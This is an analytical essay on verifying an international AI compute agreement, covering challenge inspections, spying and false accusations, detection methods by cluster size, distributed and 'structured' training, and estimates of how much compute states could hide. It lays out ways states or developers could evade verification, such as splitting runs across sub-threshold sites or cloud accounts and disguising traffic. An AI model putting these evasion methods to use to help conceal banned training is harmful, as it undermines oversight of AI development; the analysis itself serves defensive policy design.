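Suppose inspectors enter a warehouse and find 40 empty racks, a new chiller and a large power supply. The owner says a customer cancelled an order. MIRI's draft would give the state 36 hours to acknowledge a formal question and five days to answer it. Inspectors could ask to see the order and its cancellation, interview the installers separately, and check electricity meter records from months when the racks might have been full.

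If the answers did not settle the matter, Baker and colleagues propose concentrating more inspectors and intelligence on the suspected organisation. With the state's consent, inspectors could then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, the inspecting side could demand that some or all declared clusters shut down during the investigation. That would stop a violation at a declared site, but a hidden cluster would keep running. Disconnecting the suspected building from the grid and watching for generators would make more sense in that case.

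Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties when the evidence points to a violation but is not conclusive. Otherwise, a state could commit several small violations and explain each one away. The penalty should be easy to reverse if the state turns out to be innocent, so delaying its next delivery of chips would be suitable but destroying chips would not.

The parties need to agree in advance how to respond when a state refuses an inspection. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council for refusing, without proving that it is building a weapon. But Baker notes that it seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence. MIRI's council could order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips, or call for sanctions, but a council member could veto these decisions too. Other governments would then have to apply pressure on their own, and they may disagree about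 what the refusal means.

### Limiting false accusations and spying

An innocent state may welcome an inspection that clears it of suspicion. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team visited in May 1999 and found mostly empty tunnels. The visit ended a dispute that had threatened the wider nuclear deal between the two countries, though it did not reveal what North Korea had planned.

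Malicious accusations are harder to deal with. A rival might demand inspections to disrupt a company's work, and an informant might invent a secret site for money. The annual limit restricts the disruption, and Baker and colleagues suggest paying informants only after someone independently confirms their reports. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can consider making a state pay for an inspection if the state abused its right to request one. Such penalties should apply only to dishonest requests. If states had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, even fewer would risk requesting an inspection.

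Governments can use inspections to spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The reports damaged the inspectors' reputation and supported Iraq's complaint that they were spies. The IAEA has a better record. Baker cites an older report by the agency itself, which found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970.

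Inspectors at a suspected site would only need to determine whether the building held more AI chips than the agreement allowed. The precautions for routine visits, such as escorts and equipment checks, would also apply.

MIRI's draft requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team. This would keep out suspected spies, but a guilty state could reject one inspector after another while it emptied the building. The technical body is supposed to maintain lists of approved inspectors. Each state should have to approve enough inspectors when it joins, and should lose the right to object once an inspection has begun.

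## Judging how much computing power could stay hidden

Even with every available method, inspectors could not prove that a state had no hidden chips. They could only estimate how many it might have kept and judge whether that many would be dangerous. Much depends on whether the chips are in a few large sites or many small ones.

### Which methods work at which size

Scher and colleagues compared search methods at five cluster sizes, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. For international verification, they rated power monitoring as very useful at the two largest sizes and whistleblowers as very useful even at the smallest. The table below is a rougher comparison that also uses tests and cases from other sources. "Strong" means the method would probably reveal an ordinary cluster within a year or so, and "weak" means inspectors would need luck to find one.

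| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Strong | Fair | Weak | None | None |
| Electricity, observed from abroad | Strong | Strong | Weak | None | None |
| Electricity, with access to meters | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| Purchase and bank records | Strong | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| Informants | Strong | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak |
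| Inspection of the right building | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The ratings assume that the state has not put the cluster behind a larger user's electricity meter. Informants are rated as less likely to expose a small site than Scher and colleagues suggest, because so few people would know about it.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect from outside because they use less electricity and resemble far more innocent sites. A cluster of 16 chips uses about 1/6,000 as much electricity as one of 100,000. Parshall counted about 50 American industrial sites that could hide 20,000 H100s, but about 235,000 that could host 16.

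The table omits the chip balance because it depends on the total number of missing chips. A hundred thousand missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or 6,250. A search for buildings, however, depends on how the chips are spread out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because several could work together on one training run.

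### Training spread over many small sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, so they need very fast connections. Low-communication methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a while before the groups combine their results. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments that matched standard training with about 500 times less communication. But those experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters and only four servers with eight H100s each.

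A larger example is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers trained 20 copies in parallel, which exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. The model is reportedly about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Covenant-72B's developers did not compare it with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so nobody knows how much the method reduced its quality. Matching a frontier data centre this way would take thousands of copies instead of 20.

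These methods weaken any threshold applied to each site separately. If a trillion-parameter model used the same compression and each step took ten seconds, a site would compute for five minutes and then send about 27 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, the limit considered for declared sites, sending this would take about 46 minutes, which explains the estimated tenfold slowdown. At 25 gigabits a second, the speed above which MIRI's draft treats separate servers as one cluster, it would take nine seconds. The draft also bans using slower networks to work on one task, but inspectors would have to discover that the sites were working together.

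MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a loophole and explains how the draft came to limit memory. The original definition counted only computing capacity, but the revised one also covers any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Training a very large model can require 10 to 20 terabytes of memory for the weights and the records used to update them. A site below the limit could hold at most about an eighth of that, so several sites would have to share each copy and communicate much more often than if each held its own.

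MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and increases the number of sites needed fivefold. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so it could be much too high or too low.

The number of sites needed also depends on which training runs the agreement would ban. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Even with no losses from slow connections, matching the largest training run to date, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take 1,000 such sites for a year. MIRI expects a secret frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of sites. But a run of 10^24 FLOP, the size its draft would ban, would take two sites for a year.

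### Getting from one site to the network

A large network has many chances to give itself away. If each site has a 0.1% chance of exposure in a year, perhaps because a technician talks or an electrician asks questions, the chance that at least one of 1,000 sites comes to light is

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

The chance that at least one site is exposed is 0.2% for two sites and over 99.9% for 10,000, assuming that each site's exposure is independent of the others.

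If investigators find one site, the owner can say that it is a small, legal cluster, so they would need evidence of links to other sites. Serial numbers could identify the shipment the chips came in and lead investigators to the other chips in it. Bank records might show that one company pays the rent at several addresses, and the same technicians might visit them all. The servers might also contain part of a model much too large for the site to train alone.

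Network traffic could also help reveal hidden sites. A site that sent 27 gigabytes every five minutes would upload almost 8 terabytes a day, far more than most small businesses do. MIRI acknowledges that an owner can disguise traffic, but still thinks an inspection could link one site to the rest. Shared suppliers and staff may be better evidence, since they are harder to change once the network is running.

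Splitting a run among rented chips is a different problem, because the chips are already at known sites. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid money-laundering checks. A developer could train a model in stages under different accounts, run parts of the training under several accounts at once, or disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist consider the first method the simplest because it hardly changes the technical details of the training.

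The proposed solution depends on cloud companies checking customers' identities and reporting large workloads to a central body, which could identify customers by code numbers instead of names. The companies already record most of the necessary information, such as how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. If one account downloads a two-terabyte file just before another uploads one of the same size, the central body might suspect that a partly trained model has moved between them.

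Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies cooperate. That might be reasonable for private developers trying to avoid regulation, but a government with its own undeclared chips would not need a cloud company. They also count a method as successful if it makes a secret model take three years or more instead of about 18 months, because the frontier would have moved on by then. Under an agreement that stopped progress at the frontier, a model that took three years could still put a violator ahead.

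### Combining several methods

If methods succeed or fail independently, and the *k* methods have chances *p*₁ to *p*ₖ of finding a cluster, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

Take a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, and assume that in a given year satellite images have a 10% chance of revealing it, electricity data 20%, purchase records 40% and informants 30%. Together they have a chance of

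$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 70\%.$$

This is encouraging, since no single method does better than 40%. But the methods are unlikely to be independent. A state that is good at hiding one kind of evidence is probably good at hiding others. Satellites and meters could also both miss a cluster inside an old factory.

Assume instead that half of all hidden clusters are so well concealed that every method fails, while each method is twice as likely as before to find the other half. The average chance for each method is unchanged, but the combined chance is now

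$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.4) \approx 48\%.$$

In the worst case, the weaker methods find only clusters that purchase records would have revealed anyway. The combined chance is then just 40%.

Different methods of detecting hidden computing power often depend on the same information. Analysts usually find data centres in satellite images after reading about them in company announcements. A chip balance and a register of serial numbers may both rely on the same factory's records, in which case both will miss any batch of chips the factory leaves out.

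Some steps also have to succeed one after another. If inspectors have a 70% chance of getting a lead, an 80% chance of permission to inspect and an 80% chance of arriving before the chips are gone, they have only a 45% chance of confirming the violation.

Inspectors should therefore look for evidence from entirely different sources. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, for example, examined the published weights of Chinese AI models. Training starts from random initial values, and the finished weights keep traces of them. In six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, these traces matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. Tests on physical Blackwell chips confirmed the match for two of the models.

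This method works without a meter, a photograph or an informant, but only if the developer releases the weights. It cannot show how many chips were used or where they were. A Chinese company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia would probably leave the same traces. Unemployment Labs also cautions that the traces show how the weights were created, which is evidence, but not proof, that the model was trained on Blackwell chips.

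### The cost of false alarms

Using more detection methods also produces more false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could house a cluster of 1,000 chips, and each of four independent methods wrongly flags 1% of them. If inspectors visit every building that any method flags, they will check about 394 false alarms. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so these visits would take almost 20 years.

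Inspectors could inspect only buildings that at least two methods flag. That would reduce the false alarms to about six, but also reduce the chance of finding the cluster in the independent example from 70% to 26%. A better approach would be to start with cheap checks of planning records, old photographs and electricity bills for all 394 buildings, and request inspections only for those that still seemed suspicious.

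Disagreement over the number of inspections has blocked an agreement before. In early 1963, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the United States wanted about seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, because seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty the two countries signed that summer left out underground tests.

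A false alarm could also do much more harm than a wasted inspection, since it might lead to the military action that MIRI's draft permits as a last resort. The attacking state must publish its reasons, and the Executive Council reviews the action, but the review may come after the attack. Destroying a warehouse should therefore require much stronger evidence than visiting it.

### Published estimates of the hidden share

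The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project thinks that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. Plan A's 80% interval for the share of the world's computing power that might go unmonitored has an optimistic end of 0.1%. In one version of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%.

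These estimates assume that both governments cooperate. They would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, share sales records with each other, and send auditors to each other's factories and data centres. The estimates also assume that most chips are in very large facilities. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. But where chips are now does not show where a government would put chips it wanted to hide.

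The risk also depends on whose chips the percentage refers to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If each country hid 1.5% of its own share of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the United States would have about 216,000 hidden H100-equivalents and China about 30,000. The same percentage would therefore pose a much greater risk to China than to the United States.

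Some readers of Plan A expect governments to hide chips better than the estimates suggest. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could. The participant added that if both governments also learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run superintelligent AI without the other knowing.

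The record of chip smuggling supports some of this scepticism. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the 1.5% in Plan A. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Counting only legal deliveries to China would have missed all of this. But a register of serial numbers would make such gaps harder to create.

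Today's records are also too inaccurate to confirm a hidden share as small as 1.5%. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category, which had inflated its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Inspectors with access to company accounts would probably avoid that error, but not every other error in a chip balance.

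A hidden share of 1% or 2% therefore seems a reasonable target for an agreement with full access to sales records, but not a safe assumption for the agreement's first year. An estimate of 0.1% seems very optimistic for the existing stock of chips, though it is more plausible for chips made after inspectors enter the factories. The AI Futures Project has not tested its estimates in the field, and *Plan A* describes its modelling of covert projects as a "current best guess" that needs further research.

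Misuse of declared chips could be a larger gap in verification than hidden chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how much of their computing goes to developing more capable models. They think thorough audits could limit the error in these figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. This error concerns how companies use their chips, so inspectors cannot simply add it to the hidden share. But if 6% of the computing at declared sites went to forbidden work, that would be four times as much computing as a hidden 1.5% could provide.

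### What a hidden share could train

These percentages are easier to judge when converted into training runs. The table uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and assumes that each performs 10^15 FLOP a second in practice. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100s could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP a second each, which is slightly faster than the table assumes.

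| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Time to match the largest run to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 58 days | 10 months |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10^27 | 6 days | 29 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 3 × 10^28 | 28 hours | 6 days |

According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A hidden 0.1% could therefore repeat a frontier training run from early 2025 in about two months.

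The table assumes that all the hidden chips work together efficiently. If they were scattered over many sites and training were ten times slower, a hidden 1% would achieve only what the table gives for 0.1%. Developers also use many of their chips for experiments, so a secret project could not spend all its time on one final training run. However, it might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could start from a model whose weights are public or use its chips to run copies of an existing model as researchers.

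A hidden 0.1% is also much more plausible than a hidden 5%, because larger shares are harder to conceal. At 1.7 to 2 kilowatts each, 20,000 H100s need 34 to 40 megawatts, which one large industrial site could supply. A million would need 1.7 to 2 gigawatts. If a state split those million chips among sites with fewer than 1,000 each, it would have to hide more than 1,000 sites and everyone who worked at them.

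### Significant quantities and timely detection

Nuclear inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some experts think these amounts are too high, because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

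The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly it should detect a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The goal is about one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

For AI, quantity and time are more closely connected, because a few chips can do the work of many if they run for longer. The formula for the reporting threshold, *N* = *C*/(*rT*), therefore also gives a significant quantity for AI. *C* is again the size of the run and *r* the speed of each chip, but *T* is now the time the inspecting side needs to detect the project and stop it.

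| Time to detect and stop the project | Chips needed to match the largest run to date | Chips needed for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 193,000 | 390 |
| 90 days | 64,000 | 130 |
| One year | 16,000 | 32 |

If only runs as large as today's biggest were dangerous, inspectors who could stop a project within a month could tolerate a hidden share of almost 1%, while those who needed a year could tolerate less than 0.1%. If inspectors relied only on the 90-day register updates in MIRI's draft, a state could divert 130 declared chips just after one update and complete a banned run before the next.

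Discovering a project after training ends is of limited use. Inspectors can seize the chips, but someone may already have copied the model onto a storage drive. With plutonium, inspectors at least have a chance of recovering the material before anyone assembles a bomb.

An open break with the agreement could be faster than a secret project. If China held 10% of the world's capacity and took back control of all of it, it could match the largest run to date in about three days. The forecaster Tom Davidson makes the related criticism that Plan A would allow the world to accumulate many more chips, which companies could quickly redirect to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's draft would require a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to remove its AI chips or make them permanently unusable within that time, but a state that wanted to break out would have little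 reason to comply.

### How better algorithms and newer chips change the answer

Better algorithms reduce *C*, so a smaller hidden cluster becomes significant. MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, the number of chips needed would fall from 16,000 to about 1,800 after two years and to 65 after five. Sixty-five H100s cost about $2 million and would be almost impossible to find from outside.

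A hidden project would fall behind this trend if it could not learn about the new algorithms. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would help keep it behind. Plan A would publish all AI research, so the hidden project could use whatever others discovered. Plan A is meant to limit this problem by letting declared projects advance mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms. This should help, but publication would still give the hidden project a steady supply of other people's research.

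More efficient chips make a new secret cluster smaller and cooler, but they don't improve chips that a state has already hidden. A state could get newer chips only by diverting them from factories or sellers. If inspectors controlled production well, the hidden chips would gradually fail and matter less compared with the new, declared ones.

As the world's computing power grows, the hidden share can shrink even if inspectors never find the chips. A hidden stock of 300,000 H100-equivalents would be 1.5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, but only 0.15% if the total grew to 200 million, as in Plan A's scenario for early 2029. The hidden chips could still perform as many operations as before. If countries instead stopped making AI chips and dismantled many of the existing ones, a hidden cluster of 100,000 might give its owner a real advantage.

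Plan A's answer to the hidden chips depends on this difference in scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state with a hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project presents the plan's effects as predictions, and this one would probably fail if someone found a way to train dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university laboratory.

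Inspectors are also more likely to find a secret project the longer it runs. If they have a 20% chance of finding it each year, they have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years. If a better algorithm reduced the time needed to one year, their chance would fall to 20%, and if the project took only three months, it would be about 5%.
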